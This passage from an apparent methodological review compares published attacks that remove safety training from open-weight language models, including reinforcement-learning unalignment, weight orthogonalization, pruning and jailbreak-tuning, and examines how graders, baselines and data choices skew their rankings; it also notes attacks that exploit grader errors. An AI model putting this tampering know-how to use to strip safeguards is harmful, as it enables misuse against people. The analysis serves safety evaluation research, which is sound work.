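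For GPT-OSS-20B, which attack looks stronger depends on the grader. Orthogonalization averages 97 percent on the benchmarks graded by Llama Guard 3, compared with 83 percent for GRP-Oblit, the reinforcement-learning attack. But GRP-Oblit scores higher on Sorry-Bench, 91 percent to 70, and on StrongREJECT, 61 percent to 18.

### The weight of a shared grader

HarmBench has its own classifier, which agreed with human labels on 88.3 percent of 400 answers in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*. Russinovich and colleagues graded HarmBench's requests with Llama Guard 3 instead. If the five benchmarks count equally, then

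average ASR = 0.6 L + 0.2 S + 0.2 R,

where L is the mean of the three Llama Guard 3 benchmarks, S is the Sorry-Bench result and R is the StrongREJECT result. One classifier determines 60 percent of the average. Using several benchmarks does little to correct its errors, because a grader that misreads broken text will probably do so on all three.

This average is 53.1 percent for the orthogonalized Ministral 3 14B Instruct and 10.9 percent for the original. Multiplying it by normalized utility, calculated as a simple mean of the six utility ratios, gives Overall Scores of 0.21 and 0.11, so the nearly useless orthogonalized model still ranks as more successfully unaligned than the original.

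Giving each of the three graders equal weight lowers the collapsed model's average ASR from 53.1 to 29.7 percent. The GRP-Oblit version of the same model, which kept most of its abilities, changes much less, from 89.9 to 86.3 percent. For GPT-OSS-20B, equal weights widen GRP-Oblit's lead over orthogonalization from about 4 points to about 17. In both cases, the heavy weight on Llama Guard 3 helped the method that Microsoft's researchers were trying to beat. (All of these averages are recalculations from the published results.)

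### How closely safety benchmarks agree

Hossain and colleagues avoid this weighting problem by reporting one safety benchmark, StrongREJECT. To justify the choice, they measured how scores on four safety benchmarks changed across 48 combinations of model and attack. They compared the benchmarks using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two benchmarks put the 48 changes in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. StrongREJECT's correlation was 0.71 with JailbreakBench, 0.66 with SafetyGap and 0.54 with Policy-Eval. SafetyGap covers help with biological, chemical and cyber attacks, and Policy-Eval grades answers against companies' usage policies.

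These correlations show that the benchmarks measure related things, but one ranking accounts for only about 50, 44 and 29 percent of the variation in another (the squares of the correlations). The rest could come from different requests, different graders or chance. These causes can't be separated here, because the benchmarks differ in both their requests and their grading.

The correlations may also overstate how well the benchmarks agree on which deliberate attack is strongest. The comparison covers eight of the study's nine attacks, so it includes at least one of the two that use only harmless training data. Any reasonable benchmark would score harmless training well below a deliberate attack, which raises the correlation even if the benchmarks rank the strongest attacks differently. Several of those attacks differ by only a few hundredths in average StrongREJECT score.

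### Agreement with human raters

Studies that compare graders with people reach very different conclusions. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* reports that the StrongREJECT rubric agreed well with human labels, matching them on 89.5 percent of answers in one dataset and 93.0 percent in another that contains no refusals. JailbreakBench's standard grader, which asks a chat model for a single overall verdict, was right on 85.5 percent of the second dataset, but only 64.7 percent of the answers it counted as successful jailbreaks were successful according to the human labels.

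*A Coin Flip for Safety* reports that four graders, including Llama Guard 3 and the HarmBench classifier, did only slightly better than chance on average. The researchers attacked four open-weight models with requests from HarmBench, kept the answers that the small StrongREJECT model scored above 0.5, and collected human labels for 6,642 of them. This filter accounts for part of the poor result, because it removes the plain refusals that almost any grader gets right and leaves answers that one grader had already scored highly. The same four graders would do better on a mixture of ordinary answers.

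The human labels are also evidence of how accurately the small StrongREJECT model grades answers. Russinovich and colleagues used this model for one benchmark, and Halloran used it to measure refusals. The paper counts 1,437 of the answers as harmful and 5,205 as harmless, but swaps the percentages. The counts are probably right, since the paper also reports that labels became rarer as harmfulness increased. If so, about 78 percent of the answers that the model scored above 0.5 were harmless. The error rate on single answers from an unaligned model could be far lower, because one of the attacks draws up to 10,000 answers per request and so picks up a grader's rare mistakes.

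In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026), the HarmBench classifier matched human labels in 82 percent of cases, which falls between these results, although the researchers deliberately included four experiments with questionable automatic labels. None of the three studies tested models whose weights an attacker had edited, so they can't show how often Llama Guard 3 misclassifies a collapsed model's output.

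Graders can also make the opposite mistake and miss compliance. Bin Safi (2026), in *The Missing Compliance Class*, had eight graders label the same 900 answers as refusal, evasion, compliance or gibberish. The share labeled as compliance ranged from 1.0 percent with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to 24.8 percent with GPT-OSS-20B. On answers from another model, Llama 3.1 8B labeled none as compliance and put most of the compliant ones under evasion. It still agreed with the study's reference grader on 78 percent of those answers, because most were clear refusals.

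Graders disagreed about garbled text even when they had a gibberish label. Of 100 answers to encoded or disguised requests, they counted between 49 and 100 as non-refusals, depending on the grader. Bin Safi attributes this to the lack of a category for badly decoded text. The study recommends publishing how often a grader used each label, which takes no extra work and would reveal any label it never uses.

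In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), GPT-4o labeled 94 of 311 answers from Llama 3 8B Instruct to Swahili requests "invalid", and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so for 71 of 315. A grader without a label for unusable answers would have had to count these as safe or unsafe, and either choice could change the result by more than 20 percentage points.

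### When an attack is trained on a grader's scores

GRP-Oblit trains the model on rewards from a grader, GPT-4.1, which gives higher scores to answers that are harmful, detailed and address the request. The model can increase its reward by becoming more harmful or by exploiting GPT-4.1's mistakes. StrongREJECT rewards similar qualities, so some of the same exploits might also raise the model's StrongREJECT score. Orthogonalization and TwinBreak do not train the model on a grader's scores.

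Prompt attacks can also exploit a grader's mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* includes a method that uses a grader's verdicts to improve its prompts, and warns that this could favor text that fools the grader. It also found that repeatedly sampling answers and keeping the one a grader rates most harmful disproportionately exploits false positives.

Broken models can't explain GRP-Oblit's results in general. Russinovich and colleagues instructed the training grader, GPT-4.1, to penalize incoherent text, a safeguard that Llama Guard 3 apparently lacks. GRP-Oblit also raised the scores from all three test graders, which are different models from GPT-4.1. Most models trained with the full set of requests stayed close to their original scores on tests of mathematics and knowledge, which have answer keys. The scores from graders could still be inflated if the model learned to write long, confident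 answers that look more useful than they are.

Hossain and colleagues have a milder version of the same problem because they usually choose the best of 40 settings by StrongREJECT score and then report that same score. Some of the winning setting's advantage will be luck. If all 40 settings were equally harmful and each score had an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.02, the best score would be about 0.04 too high. This bias should be similar for attacks that get the same number of trials, so it affects their absolute scores more than their order. The embedding attack, which alters a model's internal inputs, does not have this bias because Hossain and colleagues did not search settings for it. Scoring the selected models again on new requests would remove the bias, and using a different grader would show whether their advantage depends on StrongREJECT.

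Human readers are a better check on the rubric than the small StrongREJECT model, which may have inherited the rubric's errors. Hossain and colleagues read ten answers from each of eight models before harmful low-rank fine-tuning and ten after. They classed 12 of the 80 answers from the original models as "incoherent", compared with one of the 80 from the altered models. The sample is small, but it suggests that the high scores after this attack did not come from broken models.

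Human labels can also correct an ASR. *A Coin Flip for Safety* multiplies the reported rate by the grader's precision, the share of flagged answers that people also consider harmful. If people judged only 5 percent of the flagged answers from the orthogonalized Ministral 3 14B Instruct to be harmful, its ASR on the Llama Guard 3 benchmarks would fall from 88.2 percent to 4.4 percent. This correction can only lower a score, because it ignores harmful answers that the grader missed. Bin Safi's results show that some graders miss most harmful answers, so people also need to read a sample of the answers marked safe.

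An easier test would isolate the suspected error in Llama Guard 3. Researchers could pair the harmful requests from the three benchmarks with deliberately meaningless answers and count how many the classifier labels unsafe. A rate near 90 percent would mean that the collapsed models could have earned their high scores without producing any harmful content. Russinovich and colleagues report no such test.

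## What did the head-to-head comparisons find?

Each of the three main studies ran several attacks and scored them in the same way. No attack appears in all three, so their rankings are hard to combine.

### Reinforcement learning and weight editing

In February 2026 Russinovich and colleagues published results for 15 models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. Four belong to Alibaba's Qwen series and four to Mistral's Ministral 3 series. Three are existing Llama and Qwen models that DeepSeek trained to reason in writing before answering. The rest are two of Google's Gemma models, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. They tested the models on 1,483 harmful requests from five safety benchmarks, and on six ordinary benchmarks covering knowledge, mathematics, common sense, truthfulness and instruction following.

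The researchers applied both versions of GRP-Oblit to every model, adjusting the settings for each model family. For weight orthogonalization, which they call abliteration, they downloaded models that other people had already edited. They ran the pruning attack, TwinBreak, with its published code. That code didn't support the Ministral models or GPT-OSS-20B, so they have TwinBreak results for only ten models.

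The table compares the attacks by Overall Score (ASR multiplied by normalized utility). The last row is a recalculation from the published scores.

| Attack | Models | Mean Overall Score |
|---|---|---|
| GRP-Oblit (many requests) | 15 | 81% |
| GRP-Oblit-1 (one request) | 15 | 79% |
| Weight orthogonalization | 15 | 69% |
| TwinBreak | 10 | 58% |
| None (original models) | 15 | 22% |

Several of the original models already answered many of the harmful requests, so the baseline scores aren't zero. DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, for example, had an average ASR of 59 percent before any attack.

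The small gap between GRP-Oblit and GRP-Oblit-1 is probably the most surprising result. When the researchers repeatedly halved the training data for three models, the attack remained effective even with a single request. This suggests the training mostly changes a general tendency to refuse, since one request can't teach a model much about the many subjects in the benchmarks.

GRP-Oblit may have had an advantage in the tests because its training requests came from one of the five safety benchmarks. The advantage seems small, since GRP-Oblit-1 didn't use that training set and scored nearly as well. Training on requests from a different benchmark also changed the average ASR on three models by only about five points or less.

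The 12-point lead over orthogonalization is harder to interpret. Orthogonalization's average includes the two collapsed Ministral models described above, and the method beat GRP-Oblit on all five safety benchmarks on both Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. TwinBreak's 58 percent average leaves out five models, so it is not strictly comparable with the others.

Russinovich and colleagues call supervised fine-tuning a direct and widely studied way to unalign a model, but they did not test it. Their claim to outperform the state of the art therefore rests on a comparison with two editing methods. Ordinary fine-tuning on harmful examples might have scored as well as GRP-Oblit on the same models.

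### Nine attacks with a common search

Hossain and colleagues presented TamperBench at KDD, a data-mining conference, in August 2026. Their 21 models have 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and most are smaller than Microsoft's. Sixteen form eight pairs from the Llama 3, Qwen3 and Mistral families. Each pair has a base model, which has only been pretrained, and its post-trained version. The other five are copies of Llama 3 8B Instruct that various researchers had trained to resist attacks.

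Eight of the 21 models are base models, which presumably had little or no safety training to remove. Including them suits a general study of tampering, but makes it harder to tell which attack best removes safety training.

Two of the nine attacks use only harmless training data, to imitate a developer who weakens a model's safety by accident. The seven deliberate attacks are full fine-tuning, low-rank fine-tuning, full fine-tuning on harmful examples in French, three versions of jailbreak-tuning, and the embedding attack, which does not change the weights. For each fine-tuning attack on each model, the researchers tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful one that stayed within their 10 percent limit on lost ability.

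The competing-objectives version of jailbreak-tuning was the strongest attack, with the highest score on 14 of the 21 models and a mean StrongREJECT score of 0.84. Full fine-tuning averaged 0.82 and low-rank fine-tuning 0.81. The other two versions of jailbreak-tuning, which use a trigger phrase and demand a style, averaged 0.79 and 0.76 respectively. Fine-tuning in French also averaged 0.76. The embedding attack raised harmfulness comparatively little on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

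The paper's main claim, that jailbreak-tuning is typically the most severe attack, fits only one of the three versions in these averages. All three add a jailbreak instruction to low-rank training and take their harmful examples from the same source as the ordinary low-rank attack, so the instruction is the main difference. Compared with the ordinary attack, the average was 0.03 higher for one version and 0.02 and 0.05 lower for the other two. Jailbreak instructions in general don't seem to make fine-tuning stronger when the attacker has no filter to evade, although one kind may help a little.

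Competing-objectives jailbreak-tuning's lead of 0.02 over full fine-tuning could easily be noise, but it also came first on 14 of the 21 models, which is better evidence. If the seven deliberate attacks were equally strong, each would come first on about three models by chance. Competing-objectives jailbreak-tuning therefore probably has a small advantage that recurs across models. The 14 wins are somewhat weaker evidence than they appear, because six of the 21 models are Llama 3 8B Instruct with or without a defense and may respond to attacks in similar ways.

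The gaps are small partly because the scores are close to the maximum of 1, which leaves little room for one attack to score higher than another. After the deliberate attacks, Llama 3 8B Instruct still refused about 10 percent of requests on average, and its answers averaged 4.82 out of 5 for specificity and 4.75 for convincingness. Putting these averages into the StrongREJECT formula gives 0.9 × (4.82 + 4.75 − 2) / 8, or about 0.85, which matches the reported average for this model. Harmless training brought the same model to an average of 0.35, so the benchmark separates deliberate attacks from accidental damage much more clearly than it separates the deliberate attacks from each other.

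Every model scored above 0.74 under its worst attack. The undefended models with 7 to 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90, and most defenses barely lowered these scores. TAR, a defense that simulates attacks during training, lowered the worst-case score the most, by 0.12. But the TAR model scored only about 18 percent on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with about 45 percent for the undefended model, so much of its apparent resistance may reflect lost ability.

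A preliminary test on larger models suggests that jailbreak-tuning's lead may depend on model size. On Qwen3-8B, the competing-objectives version scored 0.89 and low-rank fine-tuning scored 0.81. On Qwen3-32B, the scores were 0.88 and 0.86, even though Hossain and colleagues gave low-rank fine-tuning far fewer harmful examples on the larger model. This result comes from one model, and the researchers searched fewer settings for it, so the narrower gap may not hold elsewhere.

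None of the nine attacks uses reinforcement learning or weight orthogonalization (abliteration). Leaving out abliteration is odd, because the paper names it as one reason that tampering has become easier and lists the removal of refusal directions among the types of attack that TamperBench implements. One of the five defended models, ReFAT, was trained against a simulated version of that attack, so the benchmark doesn't test ReFAT against the threat it was built to resist.

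### Jailbreak-tuning and orthogonalization

Halloran's study from April 2026 is the smallest of the three, with two attacks on six models. It is also the only one that compares a form of supervised fine-tuning with a form of weight editing. Halloran ran both attacks rather than downloading edited models, and used one fixed recipe for jailbreak-tuning. The table gives refusal rates in percent, with the lower rate for each model in bold. The last three models in the table reason in writing before they answer.

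| Model | Original | Jailbreak-tuned | Orthogonalized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B Instruct | 99.4 | **24.6** | 38.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 98.4 | 24.9 | **9.9** |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 80.5 | 50.8 | **22.4** |
| Qwen3-4B Thinking | 81.2 | **34.8** | 70.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Llama 8B | 45.4 | **21.7** | 26.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Qwen 14B | 39.3 | 28.8 | **26.5** |

Jailbreak-tuning and orthogonalization each lowered refusals more than the other did on three models. The average refusal rates were nearly equal, at 30.9 percent after jailbreak-tuning and 32.4 percent after orthogonalization (both recalculated). The attacks differed much more on individual models. Orthogonalization left Llama 3.1 8B with well under half as many refusals as jailbreak-tuning did, but it left Qwen3-4B Thinking with twice as many.

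The even split includes two DeepSeek comparisons that are too close to show which attack is stronger, which makes it less informative. The rates in those comparisons differ by 4.5 and 2.3 percentage points. With a little over 300 requests, the difference between two such rates has a standard error of up to about 3.5 points if the errors are independent. Each attack won two of the four clear results.

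Reasoning models may be harder to unalign by orthogonalization. Orthogonalization cut refusals by an average of 74.4 percent on the three ordinary models and 29.3 percent on the reasoning models, while jailbreak-tuning cut them by 62.3 and 45.3 percent. However, most of the gap between the two methods on reasoning models comes from Qwen3-4B Thinking. On the two DeepSeek models, the methods' average reductions are within about two points of each other.

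Halloran's conclusion that orthogonalization is more dangerous is therefore based on the tests of attack-writing, cyber assistance and general ability rather than on the refusal rates. The jailbreak-tuned models often performed worse on those tests.

### Which attacks the studies have in common

The grid shows which attacks each study covers.

| Attack | Russinovich and colleagues | Hossain and colleagues | Halloran |
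|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning on harmful examples | No | Yes | No |
| Low-rank fine-tuning on harmful examples | No | Yes | No |
| Jailbreak-tuning | No | Yes, only harmful examples | Yes, mostly harmless examples |
| Reinforcement learning | Yes | No | No |
| Weight orthogonalization | Yes, downloaded models | No | Yes, edited for the study |
| Pruning | Yes, on 10 of 15 models | No | No |
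| Embedding attack | No | Yes | No |
| Fine-tuning on harmless data | No | Yes | No |

The Microsoft study and TamperBench have no attack in common. Halloran's study shares one attack with each of them, so any comparison of reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning would have to use that study to connect the other two.

### Why the rankings do not form a chain

The studies can be combined into a single ranking only if each attack and each measure stayed the same from one study to the next. GRP-Oblit, which uses reinforcement learning, beat orthogonalization in Microsoft's tests. Halloran judged orthogonalization more dangerous than jailbreak-tuning, and one version of jailbreak-tuning beat ordinary fine-tuning in TamperBench. If the attacks and measures were the same throughout, these results would put reinforcement learning first, followed by orthogonalization, jailbreak-tuning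 and ordinary fine-tuning.

Halloran's jailbreak-tuning attack used mostly harmless data, while the one Hossain and colleagues used in TamperBench trained on purely harmful data, so the two are different attacks. Orthogonalization may well be more dangerous than Halloran's version, but that is little evidence of how it compares with the TamperBench version.

Orthogonalization also seems to vary in strength between studies. Microsoft and Halloran both tested an orthogonalized Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and graded its answers with the small StrongREJECT model. The version Microsoft downloaded scored 35.8 percent on StrongREJECT, and between 29 and 45 percent of its answers on the other four safety benchmarks did not count as harmful. Halloran's version refused 9.9 percent of the StrongREJECT requests, which suggests a more thorough edit.

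If Halloran's refusal rate is simply one minus the average StrongREJECT score, the model scored about 90 percent. The GRP-Oblit and GRP-Oblit-1 versions of Llama 3.1 8B scored 65.0 and 72.4 percent in Microsoft's tests, so they would trail orthogonalization on this model instead of leading it. But the same conversion gives 60.7 percent for DeepSeek's 14-billion-parameter Qwen model before any attack, compared with 28.9 percent in the Microsoft study. Either the conversion is wrong or the two studies ran that model differently.

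One such difference could be whether a model reasons before it answers. *Fool's Gold* (2026), a study of defenses against unalignment, notes that tampering evaluations rarely report whether the model's thinking mode was on. This setting measurably changes how well attacks work, and an attacker who runs the model can choose it. Two studies could therefore get different results from the same attack on the same model, even if neither made a mistake.

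The outcome measures don't match either, since Microsoft's ranking uses a product and TamperBench's uses a limit. Halloran's refusal rates show no clear winner, so the middle comparison in the chain has to rely on the tests of what the altered models can do. Microsoft's researchers measured the general ability of their GRP-Oblit models, but none of the three studies tested such models on attack-writing or cyber assistance.

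The studies use different models, so their rankings might not combine even if the attacks and measures were identical. The Microsoft study shares at least three models with Halloran's but only Qwen3-8B with TamperBench. Halloran's study appears to share none with Hossain and colleagues', since Halloran used later versions of Qwen3-4B and Llama 3. The invented scores below show why this matters.

| Models | Attack A | Attack B | Attack C |
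|---|---|---|---|
| Those in study 1 | 80 | 70 | 85 (not tested) |
| Those in study 2 | 60 (not tested) | 75 | 65 |

Study 1 ranks A above B, and study 2 ranks B above C. Together, these rankings imply that A is stronger than C, but C is stronger than A on both sets of models. Neither study could show this because neither tested both A and C.

Research on defended models confirms that the ranking of attacks can depend heavily on the model. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) used probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to guide additional safety training. Some of the resulting models resisted a new orthogonalization attack, which raised the StrongREJECT score of the standard Llama 3 8B Instruct from 0.09 to 0.76. But low-rank fine-tuning removed the added safety, even with entirely harmless data. The paper's untested explanation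 is that the added safety was itself a small low-rank change to the weights, which further training could override.

*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) found that orthogonalization raised the attack success rate on models with safeguards against fine-tuning to three to five times its original level. A developer who tested only fine-tuning or only orthogonalization could mistake a defense against that type of attack for general resistance.

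### Other studies of reinforcement-learning attacks

Cao (2025) used reinforcement learning in this way before Microsoft's researchers did. *Fight Fire with Fire* describes attacks on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters using GRPO, the algorithm behind GRP-Oblit. The attack needed only one to five harmful requests, and it raised scores on a 0–10 harmfulness scale from 0–2 to 7–9. The final tests used 20 new requests on each of two subjects, biochemical hazards and cybercrime, so the results cover a much narrower range than the Microsoft study.

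Cao's harmfulness score is also the score that the attack trains the model to maximize, so some of the increase could come from exploiting the grader. A separate grader would have been a better test.

Cao argues that reinforcement learning is fundamentally more dangerous than supervised fine-tuning, because rewarding a harmful answer makes similar answers more likely. The paper's main experiment compares defended and undefended models under reinforcement learning but includes no supervised attack, so it doesn't test this claim. The defense trains a model to give very short refusals, so that no answer earns a higher reward than another and the attack has nothing to reinforce. The defended models' scores stayed at or below 2 under attack. There is no obvious reason to expect the same protection against orthogonalization, which doesn't use rewards.

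*Token Buncher* (2025) makes the comparison missing from the Microsoft study. It gave reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning equivalent computing resources and the same harmful requests, with answers added for the supervised attack, and concludes that reinforcement learning poses the greater risk. This is more direct evidence than an indirect comparison through Halloran's results, but the search for good supervised settings covered only three learning rates. One of the usual rates made a Mistral model collapse, so the researchers replaced it with a lower one. A broader search like TamperBench's might have produced a stronger supervised attack.

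*HarmRLVR* (2025), another study of harmful reinforcement learning, notes that most earlier research on harmful training dealt with supervised fine-tuning. It also summarizes a 2025 study by Rosati and colleagues, who found that proximal policy optimization and direct preference optimization (DPO) could be even more destructive than harmful fine-tuning. Proximal policy optimization is an older reinforcement-learning algorithm, and DPO trains a model on pairs of answers, one marked as better.

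The evidence on DPO is mixed, however. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026) compared six supervised and preference-based methods on four models. On Gemma 2, DPO reached an unsafety score of 0.23, while no supervised method scored above 0.11. On Llama 3.1 and Mistral, DPO had little effect, and most of the other methods did much better. The two most effective methods overall were low-rank fine-tuning and ORPO, another preference-based method. The ranking of methods can therefore change between models, even within a single study that uses one measure.

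### Comparisons across families

A later study, *Behind Harmful Compliance* (2026), tests the missing combinations in one experiment. It applies reinforcement learning, supervised fine-tuning and orthogonalization to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, then compares the behavior and internal mechanisms of the altered models. All three attacks start from the same original models, so differences between the altered models can't come from their starting points.

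This design avoids the need for a chain, but two models are too few to rank attacks in general, because the ranking can change from model to model. In Halloran's tests, orthogonalization was clearly better at reducing refusals on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-14B, while jailbreak-tuning was clearly better on the two versions of Qwen3-4B. The two-model experiment also leaves out pruning.

*Ablating Safety* (2026) proposes a common procedure for low-rank fine-tuning and for methods that, like orthogonalization, remove a direction from the model. It tests every altered model on the same security tasks, measures of general ability and requests outside the intended use. It also calls for confidence intervals that account for variation between requests, random seeds and generation settings. Such intervals would help show whether a gap like the one between 0.84 and 0.82 in TamperBench reflects a stronger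 attack or chance.

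## Which baseline methods make a comparison fair?

A baseline method is an existing attack that researchers run for comparison with a new one. The new attack can rank first because it is stronger, or because the researchers chose weak baselines, tuned them less carefully or ran them badly. The ranking is good evidence of strength only if the researchers include the strongest known attacks, put equal effort into tuning each one, give each comparable amounts of data, training and attempts, and implement them all soundly.

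None of the three main studies meets all four.

| Condition | Russinovich and colleagues | Hossain and colleagues | Halloran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest rivals | No supervised fine-tuning | No reinforcement learning or weight editing | Claim covers only the two methods tested |
| Equal tuning | Reported only for GRP-Oblit | 40 trials for most attacks | Only orthogonalization adapted to each model |
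| Comparable budget | Not matched | Same number of trials for most attacks | Not matched |
| Sound implementation | Downloaded models for orthogonalization, published code for TwinBreak | One shared toolkit | Original code for orthogonalization, with small changes |

### Which rivals to include

The number of baselines a study needs depends on its claim. Halloran claims only that orthogonalization is more dangerous than jailbreak-tuning, so comparing those two methods is enough. Russinovich and colleagues claim to beat the state of the art, and Hossain and colleagues call jailbreak-tuning typically the most severe attack. Both claims cover the whole field, but neither study tests every main family of attacks.

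Russinovich and colleagues compare GRP-Oblit with another training method in a side experiment on an image generator. They started from a version of Stable Diffusion that other researchers had trained to avoid harmful images. Training it with GRP-Oblit on 200 sexual prompts raised the share of harmful images on similar prompts from 56 to nearly 90 percent, and training on ten prompts had much the same effect. DDPO, another reinforcement-learning method, produced only a modest increase from the same ten prompts. Giving both methods the same prompts is a good design, and the researchers could have compared GRP-Oblit with supervised fine-tuning on language models in the same way by adding answers to the prompts.

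Researchers can't test every baseline, but they can explain what they leave out so that readers can judge their reasons. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) studied whether removing text on dual-use biology from a model's pretraining data makes the model harder to misuse. They compared this with circuit breaking, a defense that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text, because it had resisted tampering best in an earlier benchmark. They left out the defense TAR because it takes a lot of compute and because earlier studies had found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly and damaged other abilities.

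A competing method may also have improved since it was first published. Young (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods*, describes two refinements of orthogonalization. One changes the direction of each row of a weight matrix but not its size. The other removes the part of the refusal direction that overlaps with the model's response to harmless requests. Young also cites work in which removing several directions worked better than removing one. Halloran used the original method, so a current version might do better, which would strengthen Halloran's conclusion.

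### Where the baseline models come from

For orthogonalization, Russinovich and colleagues downloaded one altered checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's weights) for each of their 15 models. One publisher made 12 of these, and three others made one each. Five are named as second versions, which suggests that the publisher revised an earlier attempt. The effort behind this baseline therefore probably varies between models, and the study can't show by how much.

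The researchers put more consistent effort into their own method, GRP-Oblit. They tuned its settings for each model family to avoid losing utility, which directly helps the Overall Score, and stopped training early based on the training grader's scores.

One of the downloaded checkpoints may derive from a different model than the one it is listed under. Russinovich and colleagues list it as the altered version of Ministral 3 8B Instruct, but its name contains 2410, while the names of the checkpoints for the two Ministral 3 reasoning models contain 2512. If these numbers give the year and month, as they usually do in Mistral's model names, the checkpoint derives from an October 2024 model that predates the Ministral 3 series.

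The scores are consistent with a mismatch but don't prove it. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, this checkpoint scored 3 points higher than the supposed original. Among the other 14 orthogonalized models, only GPT-OSS-20B gained more than a fraction of a point. If the checkpoint comes from an older model, its normalized utility divides one model's score by another's, so it doesn't measure damage from the attack. The effect on the overall ranking is small. In a recalculation using the simple mean of the utility ratios, leaving this model out narrows GRP-Oblit's average lead over orthogonalization by less than two points.

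Russinovich and colleagues don't explain why they used public checkpoints, but the choice is defensible. People who want an unaligned model can download one without knowing how to edit weights, so these checkpoints already pose a risk. Other researchers can also download the same files and check the results.

This case is evidence about the models now in circulation, not about the strength of orthogonalization. An attacker editing a model would probably notice if it could no longer do arithmetic, as happened with two of the Ministral checkpoints, and would try other settings. Russinovich and colleagues could have kept the public checkpoints and added their own edits of a few models. A large difference between the two would have shown that the public checkpoints were a poor test of orthogonalization.

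TwinBreak's low average may also partly reflect poor settings, even though Russinovich and colleagues ran it themselves with its inventors' code. It raised the average ASR on Gemma 3 12B only from 19 to 25 percent (recalculated), while it destroyed most of the abilities of two other models. The researchers don't mention adjusting TwinBreak's settings for each model, so one set of defaults may have been too weak for Gemma and too strong for the others.

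### Different tools for the same attack

Even when researchers do their own editing, the result can depend on the software. Young compared four abliteration tools in December 2025 and measured the damage from three of them on three models. One tool tries 50 settings to find a combination that gives few refusals with little change to the model's other behavior. The other two edit the model in a single pass. The table shows percentage scores on the GSM8K mathematics test.

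| Model | Original | Searching tool | Single-pass tool 1 | Single-pass tool 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 44.6 | 40.1 | 43.6 | 44.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 48.5 | 48.4 | 47.6 | 48.3 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 70.9 | 52.1 | 72.4 | 70.5 |

The standard error of each score is about 1.3 points, so the tools are indistinguishable on Mistral 7B. On Yi 1.5 9B, the searching tool lowered the score by nearly 19 points, while the single-pass tools left it almost unchanged. A researcher who used only one tool on Yi would conclude either that orthogonalization badly damages mathematical ability or that it does no measurable harm, depending on the tool.

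Young reports refusals only for the searching tool, so these results don't show that the single-pass tools are better attacks. An edit that did nothing would also preserve every ability. The eight models edited by the searching tool still refused between 2 and 54 of 100 harmful requests, and Yi refused 25. Young counted refusals by looking for phrases, which probably overstates them. On 900 answers, this method counted 72.2 percent as non-refusals, compared with 95.7 percent for a trained classifier.

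The searching tool's poor result on Yi also shows that more tuning doesn't help if it optimizes the wrong measure. To measure unwanted change, the tool compares the first token (a word or part of a word) that the original and edited models would produce in response to harmless prompts. By this measure, Mistral changed more than Yi (0.317 compared with 0.248), but Mistral's mathematics score barely changed. Checking only the first token can easily miss damage that builds up over a long calculation.

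Young used each tool's default settings, ran each edit once and did not give the tools equal compute. The searching tool took about 45 minutes per model, while one of the single-pass tools took about two. The differences in results may therefore come from the settings as much as from the tools. Young suggests comparing the tools at equal compute or at equal refusal rates. Equal refusal rates would make the damage scores much easier to interpret, because each tool would have removed about the same amount of refusal.

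Implementation may also explain why orthogonalization did worst on Qwen3-4B Thinking in Halloran's study, where it cut refusals by only 13 percent. Halloran adapted code written for ordinary chat models, mainly by adding the tokens that signal refusal in newer models. A reasoning model writes out its thinking before it answers or refuses, so a method that looks for refusal near the start may choose a poor direction. Halloran did not test this explanation, so the result is weak evidence that reasoning models in general resist orthogonalization.

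### How much harmful data an attack uses

Of the 5,000 examples that Halloran used for jailbreak-tuning, 2 percent were harmful, while Hossain and colleagues used only harmful ones.

The percentage of harmful examples alone doesn't determine how much harmful data an attack uses. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, a May 2026 paper by Kuo and colleagues, includes a fine-tuning attack with 1,000 examples, of which 10 percent are harmful. Both that attack and Halloran's use about 100 harmful examples. But Halloran's data has 49 harmless examples for each harmful one, compared with nine in the other attack, so harmless text has much more influence on how the weights change in Halloran's attack.

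A fine-tuning attack can be strong even when only a small share of its data is harmful. Halloran chose a share of 2 percent to follow earlier work on jailbreak-tuning, in which that share cut GPT-4o's refusals by as much as 95.8 percent. On Halloran's six models, the reduction ranged from 27 to 75 percent. A larger share might have removed more refusals, but Halloran did not try one.

Hossain and colleagues tested a weaker version of ordinary low-rank fine-tuning, with 2 percent harmful data and at most 64 training steps. When they tuned a defense called Booster against this attack, the StrongREJECT score after the attack on Qwen3-8B fell from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength attack, the score stayed at 0.82 or above for both defenses they tuned, on all three models. A researcher who ran only the weak attack could have concluded that Booster works. The experiment changed both the share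 of harmful data and the training length, so it can't separate their effects.

The harmless part of the data can distort a comparison too. Halloran's study took it from a text-completion dataset built from books, which gives a model little practice in following instructions. This may explain some of the jailbreak-tuned models' large losses on IFEval. To check, Halloran could have trained the same models on the harmless part alone. If they lost just as much, the book text would be the cause, not unalignment.

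Another experiment by Halloran makes this more plausible. To see whether further training could restore refusals, Halloran fine-tuned the orthogonalized models on ordinary instruction data and found no drastic loss of helpfulness. Fine-tuning therefore doesn't have to damage a model as badly as the jailbreak-tuning recipe did. But the instruction training was also gentler than the jailbreak-tuning, so the type of data may not fully explain the difference.

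### How long the training lasts

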